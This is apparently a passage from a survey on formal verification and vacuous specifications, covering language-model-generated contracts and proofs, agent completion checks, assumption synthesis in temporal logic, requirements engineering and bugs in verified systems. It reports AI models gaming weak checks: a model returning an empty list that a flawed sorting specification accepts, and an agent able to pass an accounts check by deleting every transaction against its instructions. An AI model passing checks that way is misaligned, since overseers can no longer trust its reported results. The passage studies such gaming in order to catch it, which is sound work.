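*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same function to illustrate a fault that is harder to spot. A generated contract required the result to be as short as the shortest list in the collection, but did not require it to be one of those lists. Given [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and still satisfy the contract.

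One study had five language models write contracts and proofs for given programs from 762 tasks, then examined 7,081 results that Verus had accepted. Only 104 had a precondition that no input could meet or a postcondition that every output would meet, so completely empty contracts were rare. But only 42.3% of the accepted results passed all three of the study's checks, which were a test for empty contracts, a set of test cases, and a comparison with a reference contract.

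The other 57.7% were not all wrong. In the comparison, Verus tries to prove that the generated contract and the reference imply each other, and a failed attempt doesn't establish that they differ. About 24% of the accepted results had a demonstrated problem, meaning a concrete counterexample or a proof that the contract is empty. Even this figure depends on the references, which can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious-looking references and found likely defects in 36. One reference, for a function that finds the smallest number in an array, didn't require the result to be in the array. The comparison flagged all eleven generated contracts that did require it.

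Acceptance was still informative about individual results. Verus proved 46.8% of the accepted contracts equivalent to their references, compared with 14.5% of those it rejected at the proof stage. Acceptance was much less useful for ranking models. In one workflow, Verus accepted DeepSeek-Reasoner's results 24 percentage points more often than Llama's, but the two models' contracts showed no clear difference in correctness.

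### Proofs without a postcondition

A program can also pass verification because its contract has no postcondition. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes a program in Dafny, the Dafny verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, with ten attempts at each task.

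| Result on HumanEval | Share |
|---|---|
| Attempts that Dafny accepted | 99.1% |
| Accepted programs with no postcondition | 94.7% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition not tied to the specification | 3.4% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to the specification | 1.9% |

"Tied" means the postcondition uses at least one function or condition defined in the specification. On two harder sets of tasks, the tied shares were 2.7% and 2.3%.

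For most of these programs, Dafny had proved only that the code was well formed and would terminate, not that its output was right. The cause was probably the prompt, whose worked example had no postcondition either. The example instead listed expected results for particular inputs, and Dafny assumes these during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The programs were mostly good, and 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's standard tests, which would have given a user a reason for trust that the label "verified" did not.

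Vempaty and colleagues caution that a missing tie doesn't prove a contract vacuous. For a function that doubles a number x, the postcondition "the result equals 2x" is complete, but it fails their check because it uses no separately defined condition. A named condition that is always true would pass the check.

They also built their own system, which accepts only programs whose postconditions are tied to the specification. On one set of Rust tasks, 11.48% of the 1,080 fully verified programs failed tests that the system had not seen. On another set, 14.82% of 1,545 did. These figures aren't comparable with the HumanEval results, because the system, language and tasks differ. They also don't measure how many specifications were wrong, because an error in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also cause a failure.

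Passing the hidden tests didn't show that a specification was right either. Of the 1,316 verified programs that passed them on the second set, only 535 (40.7%) also passed a stricter evaluation that compares the precondition with a reference and tests whether the postcondition rejects wrong outputs.

### An empty list and an impossible hypothesis

Models can also exploit a weak specification that someone else wrote. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. One specification was meant to describe sorting a list and removing duplicates. It required the result to be sorted and, for every x,

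x ∈ result ⟺ (x ∈ input ∧ x occurs exactly once in result)

A model submitted a program that always returns the empty list, and the verifier accepted it. The specification said that x is in the returned list if and only if x occurs exactly once in that list. When the list is empty, both sides are false for every x, so the equivalence holds.

The formula mistakenly puts the count of x in the result on the right, which lets the program omit x. The formula therefore accepts any sorted selection of the input's elements without repeats. For the input [5, 3, 5], it accepts [3, 5], [3], [5] and the empty list. Because it rejects [5, 3], it isn't always true, so a test for empty contracts would not flag it. The task file included an example with the correct output, but only as a comment. Running that example would have revealed the program's error.

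Bursuc and colleagues had blocked obvious shortcuts, such as replacing the postcondition with "true" or telling the verifier to assume a contradiction. The model used neither, and its program satisfies the formula it received. In a random sample of successful programs, they found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and a further 15% were poorly translated from another language.

A theorem's hypotheses act as its precondition. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a project that translates a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. One entry concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function of complex numbers. The source orders the zeros with positive real and imaginary parts by absolute value, but the Lean version ordered them by increasing real part.

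No such list exists. Far from the origin, some zeros lie ever closer to the real axis, and by symmetry others approach the imaginary axis. Some zeros therefore have real parts as small as we like, so no zero can come first. The hypotheses contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. Lean correctly accepted a proof of the theorem, but we learn nothing from the theorem about the actual zeros.

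Every language-model judge in the comparison accepted the translation as faithful, but a goal-independence check flagged it. This check replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary placeholder and reruns the same proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory. Vacuity detection in model checking similarly replaces a guarantee with false.

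Mei and Douglas found the contradiction in the Fresnel theorem by reviewing the proof and developed the check in response, so this example doesn't show how many other errors the check would find. Their vacuity checks, which also look for suspiciously easy proofs, raised 12 flags on 617 statements from research projects. Four pointed to real defects and eight were false alarms.

### Agents that finish by deleting the work

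An agent's completion check is often an ordinary program with no formal specification, but it too can be vacuous. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) studied software in which an agent attempts a task, a separate check decides whether the task is done, and a budget limits the number of attempts. They call a check vacuous if it passes when the work it should examine is missing or empty.

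In one task, an agent had to repair a set of accounts. The check required total debits to equal total credits and every transaction to have a category. The agent could pass by deleting all the transactions, since both totals would then be zero and no uncategorized transactions would remain. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the check didn't enforce this.

Another check was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It took the abbreviations of law reports from a reference file and searched the document for citations that used them. The search missed an invented case from a series that wasn't in the file, so the check had no citations to examine and passed the document.

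Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for such faults by damaging finished work, a technique that software testers call mutation:

1. They started from work that the check had accepted.
2. A program emptied the file, or replaced its contents with blank space or filler text. The type of damage determined in advance whether the check ought to reject the result.
3. They ran the check on the damaged copy.

To keep the damage independent of the checks, they set up their software so that its build fails if the program that does the damage reads or runs a check. Five AI agents produced more damaged copies after seeing only the purpose of each task.

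Bhardwaj and colleagues report 47 defects in the checks for the catalogue's 69 tasks. They class all 47 as vacuity, in which a check passes even though the work is missing, but by their own breakdown at most 34 were wrongful passes. In 20 cases a check accepted bad work, and in 14 it still did so after a partial repair. Another 11 checks reported that they couldn't run when they should have rejected the work, and 2 rejected good work.

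After the repairs, the checks rejected all 209 damaged copies that they should have rejected. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspected this showed only that they had fixed every flaw this kind of damage could reveal. They left the checks unchanged and tried a new kind of damage, which kept a document's structure but removed its content, for example by leaving a contract's headings with no text beneath them. The checks accepted 14 of 60 such copies (23.3%, 95% interval 14.4% to 35.4%).

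The checks passed 21 of the original 67 damaged copies. Bhardwaj and colleagues reviewed those 21 and excluded seven because the damage hadn't broken the requirement. For example, one task was to remove fixed waiting times from a set of tests, and emptying the tests still met that requirement.

The 23.3% describes how one team's checks handled one kind of artificial damage, not the share of finished tasks that were wrong, and real agents may fail in other ways. The same team wrote the tasks, the checks and the damaging program, so a fault they didn't think of could be missing from all three. This happened at least once. Two outside AI agents audited the code and found checks that relied on information supplied by the thing being checked. One rule required every pass to come with an explanation, but an empty explanation could be programmed to report that it wasn't empty. Damaging the agent's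 work could not have revealed this fault, because it was in the software around the checks.

### What each remedy catches

| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability test: can any input meet the precondition, and can any output break the postcondition? | Contracts that require nothing | Contracts that require too little, such as the sorting specification |
| Tie to the specification | Missing postconditions | Named conditions that are always true; it also rejects some good contracts |
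| Negative test cases: does the contract reject known wrong outputs and invalid inputs? | Weak contracts, with a concrete example of the fault | Errors that no test case happens to show |
| Mutation of finished work | Completion checks that accept missing or hollow work | Kinds of damage nobody tried, and faults outside the work itself |
| Goal-independence check | Proofs that rely on contradictory hypotheses | Theorems without a finished proof, and conclusions that are merely too weak |

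The satisfiability test is the only one of these that needs no test cases, reference or finished work, so it makes sense to run it first. The classical substitutions are similarly easy to apply when a model writes temporal formulas. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) uses them to discard vacuous requirements that a model wrote for computer chips. None of the 11 earlier systems in its comparison checked for vacuity.

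Negative test cases are the most direct remedy for a weak contract, but their value depends on how engineers choose them. Wang and colleagues made 943 altered contracts, each stricter or looser than the original in a known way. Wrong outputs exposed 334 of 415 loosened postconditions, and invalid inputs exposed 46 of 62 loosened preconditions. In one miss, they deleted the condition N > 0. Every invalid input in the test set also broke another condition, so the altered contract still rejected them all. A better test set would include inputs that each break only one condition.

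Bhardwaj and colleagues repair a vacuous completion check by adding a requirement that the work exist. The accounting check now requires each of the original transactions to be present, so it also catches an agent that deletes only some of them. Someone still has to decide how much work must be present, and a check that requires too much will reject good work.

Requiring work to pass several checks can never let through more bad work than requiring only one of them, but it can reject more good work. Mei and Douglas measured both effects on 471 translated statements. When a GPT-5.5 judge worked alone, 15.7% of the statements it accepted were wrong. With their full set of checks, that share fell to 4.8%, but the share of correct statements flagged rose from 17.6% to 45.1%.

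### What would make the label reliable

Someone who relies on a "verified" label needs to know what share of the items that carry it are wrong, which Mei and Douglas call the accepted-error rate. This rate depends on both the checks and how often the model makes mistakes. In their test set, 289 of the 471 statements were wrong, far more than a good model would produce. If only 10% had been wrong and the checks had performed equally well, the accepted-error rate would have been about 0.3% instead of 4.8%.

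The same calculation applies to the 23.3% for agents. If one in five submissions were defective in the way Bhardwaj and colleagues tested, and the checks never rejected good work, about 5.5% of accepted submissions would be defective. If agents submitted such defective work more often, perhaps because they had learned that it passes, that share would rise even with the same checks.

The most convincing measurement would therefore take a random sample of accepted items from actual use and compare each with the original request, using people or tests not involved in writing the specification or the check. If 300 items contained no errors, the accepted-error rate would probably be below about 1%, by the same reasoning as for the robot's low-battery trials. The inspection by Bursuc and colleagues comes closest because it sampled successful programs at random, but it covered only five for each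 language and source.

A result like this would hold only for the model and the kind of task in the sample. A team that switches models would need a new sample, even if the verifier accepts more of the new model's programs, because Wang and colleagues found that a higher acceptance rate often didn't come with better contracts.

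## How weak or strong the assumptions should be

Most designers avoid assumptions that nothing can satisfy, but they still have to decide how much to assume about the environment. Weaker assumptions cover more of what could happen, so an agent that is correct under them must meet its guarantees in more situations. If they are too weak, no agent can comply and the synthesis tool returns nothing. Stronger assumptions make synthesis succeed, but sometimes only because they exclude things that really happen. For the mine pump, for example, Georgescu and colleagues assumed "for simplicity" that methane and high water never occur together.

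Strengthening an assumption never makes a conditional guarantee harder to satisfy. If a robot delivers on every trace where the door opens infinitely often, it also delivers on every trace where the door opens every ten steps. A designer who keeps adding assumptions can therefore always get a controller eventually, if necessary by assuming a contradiction, so a synthesis tool's success is no evidence that the assumptions are true.

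### What carries over from a model to the real building

Suppose the courier's building has only four possible behaviours. The robot works properly, waiting beside the door and delivering whatever it holds when the door opens. It must satisfy G(parcel → F deliver), which means that every parcel is eventually delivered.

| Behaviour | Do people hand in parcels? | Does the door keep opening? | Requirement |
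|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | yes | yes | holds, because the robot delivers |
| Lockout | yes | no | fails |
| Open day | no | yes | holds vacuously |
| Holiday | no | no | holds vacuously |

An engineer rarely knows exactly which behaviours can occur, so they check the robot against a model. The model is an over-approximation if its set of behaviours M contains the set of real behaviours R (R ⊆ M).

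Let M contain the workday, the open day and the holiday. The requirement holds on all three, so it also holds on whichever of them really occur. If M contains only the open day and the holiday, nobody hands in a parcel in the model, so nobody does in the real building either, and the pass is vacuous in both. These two results carry over because they are true of every behaviour in M, and the real behaviours are a subset of M.

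A witness, however, may not exist in the real system, because it shows only that some behaviour in M triggers the requirement. In the model with three behaviours, the workday is a witness. If the real building has only open days and holidays, this witness is spurious and the robot satisfies the requirement vacuously there. A vacuity check on a coarse model can therefore prove that a pass is vacuous in the real system, but can't prove that it is non-vacuous.

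"Unrealizable" doesn't carry over either. If M contains the lockout, no robot can meet the requirement in the model, even if nobody ever locks the real door. This is the usual reason for adding an assumption. (The same reasoning applies if people react to the robot, provided that the model allows every reaction they might really have.)

Suppose M contains all four behaviours, and the engineer assumes that the door keeps opening. If A is the set of behaviours that satisfy this assumption, the tool now checks only M ∩ A, which contains the workday and the open day. M contained every real behaviour, but M ∩ A may not. If lockouts really happen, the proof doesn't cover them. The engineer needs R ⊆ A, and no calculation on M can establish this because it is a fact about the building.

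Adding the assumption that the door stays shut leaves no behaviours that satisfy all the assumptions. Every guarantee then holds vacuously, including that the robot delivers every parcel and that it never delivers any.

Bloem and colleagues want assumptions to be an abstraction of the environment's specification, mainly to keep synthesis manageable. If the environment meets that specification, such an assumption also allows everything the environment does (R ⊆ A), though it may allow things the environment never does.

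### When the model misjudges the assumption

A model can contain every real behaviour and still give a false pass, if it is wrong about where the assumption holds. Take the specification

GF open → G(parcel → F deliver)

and suppose that on workdays people only ever leave the door ajar. The robot fits through, so the designer counts an ajar door as open. The model has just two positions for the door and records ajar as shut.

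In the model, the assumption is now false on the workday, the lockout and the holiday, so any robot passes on those days. The assumption is true on the open day, when someone props the door wide open, but nobody hands in a parcel that day. A robot without a battery therefore passes on all four behaviours, even though it violates the specification on a real workday.

The safe way to round a doubtful case is to count it as meeting the assumption and missing the guarantee, because the assumption is on the left of the implication and the guarantee is on the right. If the model records an ajar door as open, the robot without a battery would fail the specification. A good robot might also fail, if some ajar doors are too narrow to get through. Rejecting a good robot wastes the engineer's time, but it doesn't certify a useless one.

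### The search for a weakest assumption

When a specification is unrealizable, a tool can look for the missing assumption. Chatterjee and colleagues require that the assumption be sufficient, meaning that some agent can comply once it is added, and that the environment be able to satisfy it whatever the agent does. The second condition excludes contradictions and assumptions that the agent could break. They want the weakest assumption that meets both conditions, but there may be no single weakest one.

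Suppose the courier must choose between a front door and a back door at the start, and wait at the chosen door until it opens. Assuming that the front door eventually opens is sufficient, and so is assuming that the back door does. Any assumption weaker than both would have to allow every case in which at least one door opens, which is insufficient because the courier may be waiting at a door that stays shut. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* pairs each strategy with the inputs on which it succeeds. In this pairing, the two assumptions belong to two strategies, neither of which dominates the other.

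Logical weakness can also be a poor guide to choosing an assumption, because a weaker assumption may restrict the agent instead of the environment. Suppose a courier robot must deliver one step after every request but can't deliver at two consecutive steps. A natural assumption is that people never make two requests in a row. A weaker one is that they never do so unless the robot makes an unrequested delivery at some point. Under the weaker assumption, one unrequested delivery would require the robot to handle consecutive requests, which it can't do. The robot must therefore never make an unrequested delivery, although the original requirement allowed it.

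Chatterjee and colleagues ran into the problem while specifying hardware. In a simplified version of one draft, an arbiter must grant every request at some later step, but must not grant at the step right after a cancel signal or another grant. An environment that cancels at every step can keep any arbiter from meeting this specification.

| Assumption | Is it sufficient? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
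| G ¬cancel | yes | The arbiter can ignore the cancel signal altogether |
| GF ¬cancel | yes | It restricts the environment even when there are no requests |
| G(request → F ¬cancel) | no | The environment can still defeat every arbiter |
| G(request → XF ¬cancel) | yes | Weaker assumptions are also sufficient |

The last two differ by one operator. In the third, the step of the request counts, so the environment can send a request with cancel off and wait one step. If the arbiter doesn't grant the request at that step, the environment cancels from then on. If the arbiter does grant it, the environment sends a second request, again with cancel off, and then cancels forever. The arbiter can't grant twice in a row, so the second request goes unanswered. Infinitely many sufficient assumptions lie between these two.

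Their algorithm works on the synthesis game in two steps:

1. It finds the states from which the agent could still succeed if the environment cooperated, and forbids the environment's moves out of this set. This gives the unique smallest safety assumption that doesn't rule out any cooperative way of staying in the set, and it takes polynomial time.
2. It looks for moves that the environment must make fairly. If the play keeps returning to the state where such a move is available, the environment must make the move infinitely often.

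Finding the smallest sufficient set of fair moves is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known. Chatterjee and colleagues instead start by assuming that all the environment's moves are fair, then drop these assumptions one at a time as long as the agent can still win. Every move in the final set is needed, but a different set might be smaller.

For the arbiter, the algorithm found an assumption weaker than the first two in the table. Chatterjee and colleagues could write it only as an automaton, not as an LTL formula. A designer who can't read an assumption will find it hard to judge whether it is true. And since the algorithm uses only the specification, if a caretaker might brick up the only door, it would add the assumption that the caretaker never does.

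### A lift that needs callers all night

Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, aimed for assumptions that a designer can read. Their method starts from a counterstrategy, a way for the environment to defeat every agent:

1. The tool computes a counterstrategy for the unrealizable specification.
2. It finds simple formulas that are true on every run of the counterstrategy.
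3. It negates them. Each negation is a candidate assumption that rules out this counterstrategy.
4. It discards candidates that contradict the existing assumptions.
5. It adds a remaining candidate and tests whether the specification is now realizable. If not, it repeats the process with a new counterstrategy, up to a set depth.

One of their examples is a lift that serves three floors, with a button for each. A pressed button stays on until the lift arrives. The lift must answer every call, and it may move up only while some button is on. This specification is realizable. The designer then adds a guarantee that the lift visits every floor infinitely often. This makes it unrealizable, because the lift can't go up if nobody ever presses a button.

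The counterstrategy is to press nothing. On each of its runs, all the buttons are off at some step, they are off at two consecutive steps, and from some point on they are off forever. Negating these facts gives three candidates, where *b* means that at least one button is on:

| Candidate | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| G b | Some button is on at every step | Discarded, because all buttons start off |
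| G(¬b → X b) | After any step with all buttons off, someone presses one | Makes the specification realizable |
| GF b | People call the lift infinitely often | Makes the specification realizable |

No real building would meet the second assumption, which requires a button to be on at least every second step, even at night and at weekends. The assumption still passes both of the algorithm's tests, because it is consistent and makes the specification realizable. Alur and colleagues consider GF b more reasonable and leave the choice to the user.

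The two assumptions also differ in what happens when they fail. G(¬b → X b) is a safety assumption, so the first two consecutive steps with no button on violate it permanently. Under strict semantics, the specification then requires nothing more of the lift, even when people call it the next morning, whereas before the repair it required the lift to answer every call. If GF b fails, all the buttons are off from some point on. Since a button stays on until the lift arrives, nobody can be waiting after that point, and the lift is only freed from visiting floors where nobody has called it.

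An unrealistic assumption can be harder to spot when it is split across several rules. Alur and colleagues took a specification of ARM's bus and deleted the assumption that the device serving a transfer is ready infinitely often. Their tool recovered the assumption, but it also generated a pair of rules as an alternative. The first rule is that if the device is ready, a certain master does not request the bus at the next step. The second is that if the device is not ready, that master does not request the bus at the next step. Each looks like an ordinary protocol rule, but together they mean that this master never requests the bus after the first step.

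The user of this method must also choose which variables the candidate assumptions may mention. In another example, the variables are a request signal and a clear signal. If the user selects both, one candidate is "clear is never on without a request". If the user selects only the clear signal, the corresponding candidate is "clear is never on", which is simpler but excludes more environment behaviors.

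Cavezza and Alrajeh (2016), in *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement*, remove this choice. Their tool takes the guarantees that the counterstrategy violates and computes a Craig interpolant, a formula that shows why two other formulas contradict each other using only the variables they share. The tool then negates the interpolant to get candidate assumptions. Cavezza and Alrajeh report weaker assumptions than earlier methods produced, and solutions where those methods found none. Their tool is better at finding what made the specification unrealizable, but it uses no more information about the real environment than earlier tools did.

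### Counting what an assumption rules out

Implication often can't rank two candidate assumptions, because neither implies the other. *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae* (Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, 2018) proposes a score based on how many different beginnings of a trace an assumption allows.

Suppose a model has three variables, for a door, a window and a lamp, so each step has 8 possible combinations of values. If we assume that the door and the window are always open, 2 combinations remain at each step, which gives 2ⁿ beginnings of length n out of 8ⁿ. If we assume that the lamp is always on, 4 remain, which gives 4ⁿ. The score is the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, which is log₈ 2 = 1/3 for the first assumption and log₈ 4 = 2/3 for the second. The second is weaker by this measure, although neither implies the other.

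A liveness assumption on its own rules out no finite beginning, so it needs another measure. Cavezza and colleagues add a second score for the traces that the liveness assumptions exclude. A higher first score means a weaker assumption, and if the first scores are equal, a lower second score does. For the lift, the scores, which include the original assumptions about the buttons, are as follows, from strongest to weakest:

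| Added assumption | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| After any step with all buttons off, someone presses one | 0.7746 | 0 |
| Button 1 is on infinitely often | 0.7925 | 0.695 |
| Button 2 or 3 is on infinitely often | 0.7925 | 0.5975 |
| Some button is on infinitely often | 0.7925 | 0.5 |

The measure ranks the unrealistic assumption as the strongest. It also distinguishes more pairs of assumptions than implication does. For a bus with two masters, it distinguished 88.9% of 36 pairs, compared with 63.9% for implication. For four masters and 136 pairs, the figures were 79.4% and 69.1%. The measure still misses some differences in strength. For example, "the lift is always stopped" and "once stopped, the lift stays stopped" both score 0, although the second is weaker.

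A larger problem is that the score treats all excluded behaviours alike. In a version of the lift with an alarm that stops it, Cavezza and colleagues compared the assumptions "nobody ever presses button 1" and "the alarm never sounds". The alarm assumption was rated weaker, with a first score of 0.3746 against 0.3694, because it excludes only traces that end with the lift stopped. But those may be the traces the designer most needs the controller to handle.

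### Assumptions that leave the other side room

Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, keep the two conditions that Chatterjee and colleagues set and add a third. An assumption is permissive if it holds on every trace where the agent achieves its goal. If Φ is the goal, Ψ is the assumption and L gives the traces that satisfy a formula, the condition is

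L(Φ) ⊆ L(Ψ)

Suppose the courier robot's designer assumes that the door keeps opening and shutting forever. This assumption is sufficient, but a caretaker who props the door open permanently would violate it, even though the robot could then deliver at any time. The assumption is therefore not permissive. Assuming only that the door is open infinitely often would allow the caretaker to prop it open.

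This matters most when another team is building the environment, since the courier's assumption then becomes a requirement on that team's component. If the assumption excludes solutions that would have worked, the teams may fail to find a pair of components that work together, even though one exists.

Anand and colleagues build their assumptions from three kinds of rule. The environment must never make certain moves, may make others only finitely often, or must keep making at least one move from a group if the play keeps reaching states where those moves are available. The groups are more flexible than the single fair moves of Chatterjee and colleagues. If people can open the door either by hand or with a switch, a group requires only that they keep using at least one of the two. Some of these rules may apply only while the play keeps visiting certain states.

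They also give up on finding the smallest assumption, which makes the problem much easier. For parity games, a general form of the synthesis game, their algorithm takes time on the order of n⁴ for n states. It finished on all 230 benchmark games, in 65 seconds on average. Their re-implementation of GIST, an earlier tool that uses single fair moves, was slower on every game. It exceeded the one-hour limit on 59 games and found no assumption on another 20.

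*Contract-based synthesis* is the natural use of such assumptions, and *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (2023) studies it for two components, each with its own objective. However, a permissive assumption can still be false. If one move by the caretaker would make delivery impossible, every trace with that move is a failure, so a permissive assumption may exclude the move no matter how often caretakers make it.

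In *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies*, Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing one assumption in advance. Their controller attaches to each possible output a condition on what the controlled system must be able to do for that output to be safe. In one example, a scheduler must assign every new task to one of two processors and never to a busy one. If each processor is busy for exactly one step after receiving a task, a standard tool would typically return a controller that alternates between them, but this controller may fail on slower processors. Their controller instead allows a task to go to a processor only if that processor is free.

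The tool learns these conditions from a few example systems and checks them against a model of each new one. The check catches a wrong condition before the controller runs, provided the model includes everything the new system can do. So far, the method covers only safety requirements.

### Choosing between candidates

A designer can also start with a strong assumption and relax it. Bloem and colleagues describe a method by Topcu and others that weakens safety assumptions as far as GR(1) synthesis allows without extra outputs. It does so in much finer steps than a person would. The resulting controller handles any environment behavior the weaker assumptions allow. Other methods repair the controller after the environment violates an assumption, as *INPROVF* (2025) does for robots using language models.

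Formal tests can eliminate candidate assumptions that are insufficient or that the agent could break. If one of the remaining candidates implies another, the weaker one is usually preferable, as long as it doesn't restrict the agent the way the rule about unrequested deliveries did. To choose among any that are left, the designer needs information that the specification doesn't contain.

A tool would help most by showing, for each candidate assumption, a behaviour that the model allows but the assumption rules out. For G(¬b → X b), this would be two consecutive steps with all the buttons off. Anyone who has worked in the building knows that this happens, and one real occurrence is enough to reject a safety assumption. No finite record can refute GF b, but the designer can still check what the lift would be required to do for its passengers if the assumption failed.

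Where neither candidate assumption implies the other, records of how often each one failed can help in choosing between them. If the front door stayed shut on 3 of the last 1,000 days and the back door on 40, the courier should wait at the front, even if the assumption about the back door has the better weakness score. That choice might change if those 3 days were the ones when the courier had urgent medicine to deliver.

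How strong an assumption should be also depends on whether anyone can make it true. If another team is building the door's controller, the designer can put "opens within ten steps of a knock" into that team's specification and test the result. A strong assumption is then reasonable because that team is responsible for meeting it. Nobody can require the lift's passengers to keep pressing buttons, so a strong assumption about them lacks this justification.

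## Whether a deployed agent's assumptions can be shown to hold

Suppose the courier's designer has avoided every fault described so far. The specification is well-separated, the robot waits beside the door, and a model checker has proved that every parcel arrives the same day if people open the door within an hour of each knock. To predict whether the parcels will arrive, the building's owner still needs to know whether people open the door that quickly, and no calculation on the model can establish that.

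Supporters of formal methods say the proof still helps, because it reduces a broad question about the robot and the building to one specific claim that the owner can check. Sceptics answer that most agents rely on many such claims, some are too vague to check, and nobody can be sure the list is complete.

### Facts about the world and duties of the machine

Requirements engineers, who work out what software should achieve before anyone writes it, separate these two kinds of statement. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) explains the separation with a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. A small computer can lock and unlock the turnstile's barrier. It can sense when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, but not whether anyone has entered.

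One of the zoo's requirements is that entries never exceed payments. The machine can't follow this as an instruction, because it can't count entries. Facts about the turnstile let us derive a rule that it can follow:

1. Each visitor has to push the barrier before entering, and the next visitor can't push until the first has entered. Entries therefore never exceed pushes.
2. It is enough, then, to keep pushes from exceeding payments.
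3. Nobody can push a locked barrier, so the machine should keep the barrier locked whenever pushes equal payments.

The rule in the last step is the specification, S. If W stands for the facts about the turnstile and R for the requirement, the argument has the form

W ∧ S → R

The machine only has to satisfy S. If a visitor climbs over the barrier, they enter without pushing, so W is false. The visitor has then entered without paying, even though the machine satisfied S.

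Jackson and Zave call factual statements like W indicative and wishes like R optative. They keep the two in separate descriptions because the wording often doesn't show which is which. *Optative vs. indicative moods*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Washington, gives the example that everyone on an escalator is wearing shoes. This is false as a fact as soon as one barefoot passenger steps on, but as a wish it means that someone has to stop barefoot passengers. The students who wrote their robot's "freeze mode" rules as assumptions had confused wishes with facts.

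An indicative statement must also hold whatever the machine does. "The door keeps opening" is not indicative if the robot can block the door, so the well-separation test can be seen as checking whether a designer's assumptions are facts about the environment. D'Ippolito and colleagues brought the same distinction into synthesis. Their factory model describes what the robot arm can do with a product, and their goals include the order in which the arm must use the tools.

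Jackson and Zave also try to claim no more than they know. They state that nobody can push the barrier while it is locked, but only if lock and unlock signals alternate. If the machine sends two lock signals in a row, the mechanism might ignore the second or break, so they leave that case open. They write each fact so that someone watching the turnstile could disprove it. According to Zave, the turnstile is a complete example of the framework the two published in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997).

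### What a proof adds to a probability

Suppose we have proved that every trace satisfying the assumption A also satisfies the guarantee G. The probability of the guarantee then splits into two parts:

Pr(G) = Pr(A) + Pr(G and not A) ≥ Pr(A)

The proof shows only that the guarantee is at least as probable as the assumption. The guarantee is more probable than that if the agent sometimes succeeds when the assumption fails. A courier that stops work whenever its assumption fails would never do so, but an agent with duties that still apply can. If the assumption holds with probability 0.90 and the agent succeeds in half of the remaining cases, the guarantee holds with probability 0.95.

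Most guarantees rest on several assumptions. If a guarantee rests on ten independent assumptions and each holds with probability 0.99, all ten hold with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. If the assumptions are not independent, that probability can range from 0.90, when no two ever fail together, to 0.99, when all ten always fail together. If we don't know how the failures are related, each assumption must hold with probability at least 0.999 to ensure that all ten hold with probability at least 0.99.

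These probabilities also depend on the length of time they cover. If an assumption holds each day with probability 0.99, independently of other days, it holds throughout a 30-day month with probability 0.74.

Pr(A) has to be the probability that the assumption holds with the robot in the building. A designer might find from last year's records that people opened the door within an hour of 99% of knocks. But if the robot parks in front of the door, the assumption fails every time and the bound falls to zero. Even a robot that keeps clear of the door may change the figure, because people may respond to its knocks less promptly than to a colleague's.

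The designer also needs an assumption that records can provide evidence for or against, such as that the door opens within an hour of each knock. No finite record can confirm or refute the assumption that the door opens infinitely often.

### Bugs in verified systems

The best-known field evidence comes from distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate and any of them may fail. *Verdi* (Wilcox, Woos and colleagues, 2015) presented the first machine-checked proof that Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent, is linearizable. This means that the copies behave like a single copy to clients, and each operation takes effect at one moment between the request and the reply.

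Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reviewed and tested three verified systems: Verdi, IronFleet and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, many with serious consequences such as crashing servers, returning incorrect results to clients, and invalidating the guarantees that the proofs were supposed to provide. The bugs arose because the verified parts relied on a wide range of assumptions that turned out to be false.

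MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on this work, locates the bugs at the boundary between verified and unverified code. A verified program still relies on an ordinary operating system to send its messages and on people to run the verifier correctly. The specification is also unverified and can be too weak. Suppose a client sends a payment request, the reply gets lost, and the client resends the request. If the specification doesn't require the server to carry out each request at most once, a server proven to meet it may pay twice.

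Both sides can use this result. As supporters would expect, the bugs came from assumptions, so engineers know where to direct their tests. But experts made these false assumptions about computers and networks, whose behavior is far better documented than that of people in a corridor. The count of 16 bugs doesn't show how often the systems failed in use, or whether verification made them more reliable than similar systems without proofs.

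### Driving rules that assign blame

Self-driving cars need assumptions about people. In 2017, researchers at the company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules meant to ensure that a car never causes a collision as long as other road users behave reasonably. One rule sets the distance to the car in front. If both cars travel at speed v and the car behind doesn't accelerate before it brakes, the rule simplifies to

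d = vρ + v²/(2b) − v²/(2B)

where ρ is the response time of the car behind, b is the braking it can be sure of, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of one second, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is 20 + 50 − 25 = 45 metres.

| What is different | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 m |
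| The car in front brakes at 10 instead of 8 | 50 m |
| Worn tyres reduce the following car's braking from 4 to 3 | 62 m |
| The car in front hits a wall and stops at once | 70 m |

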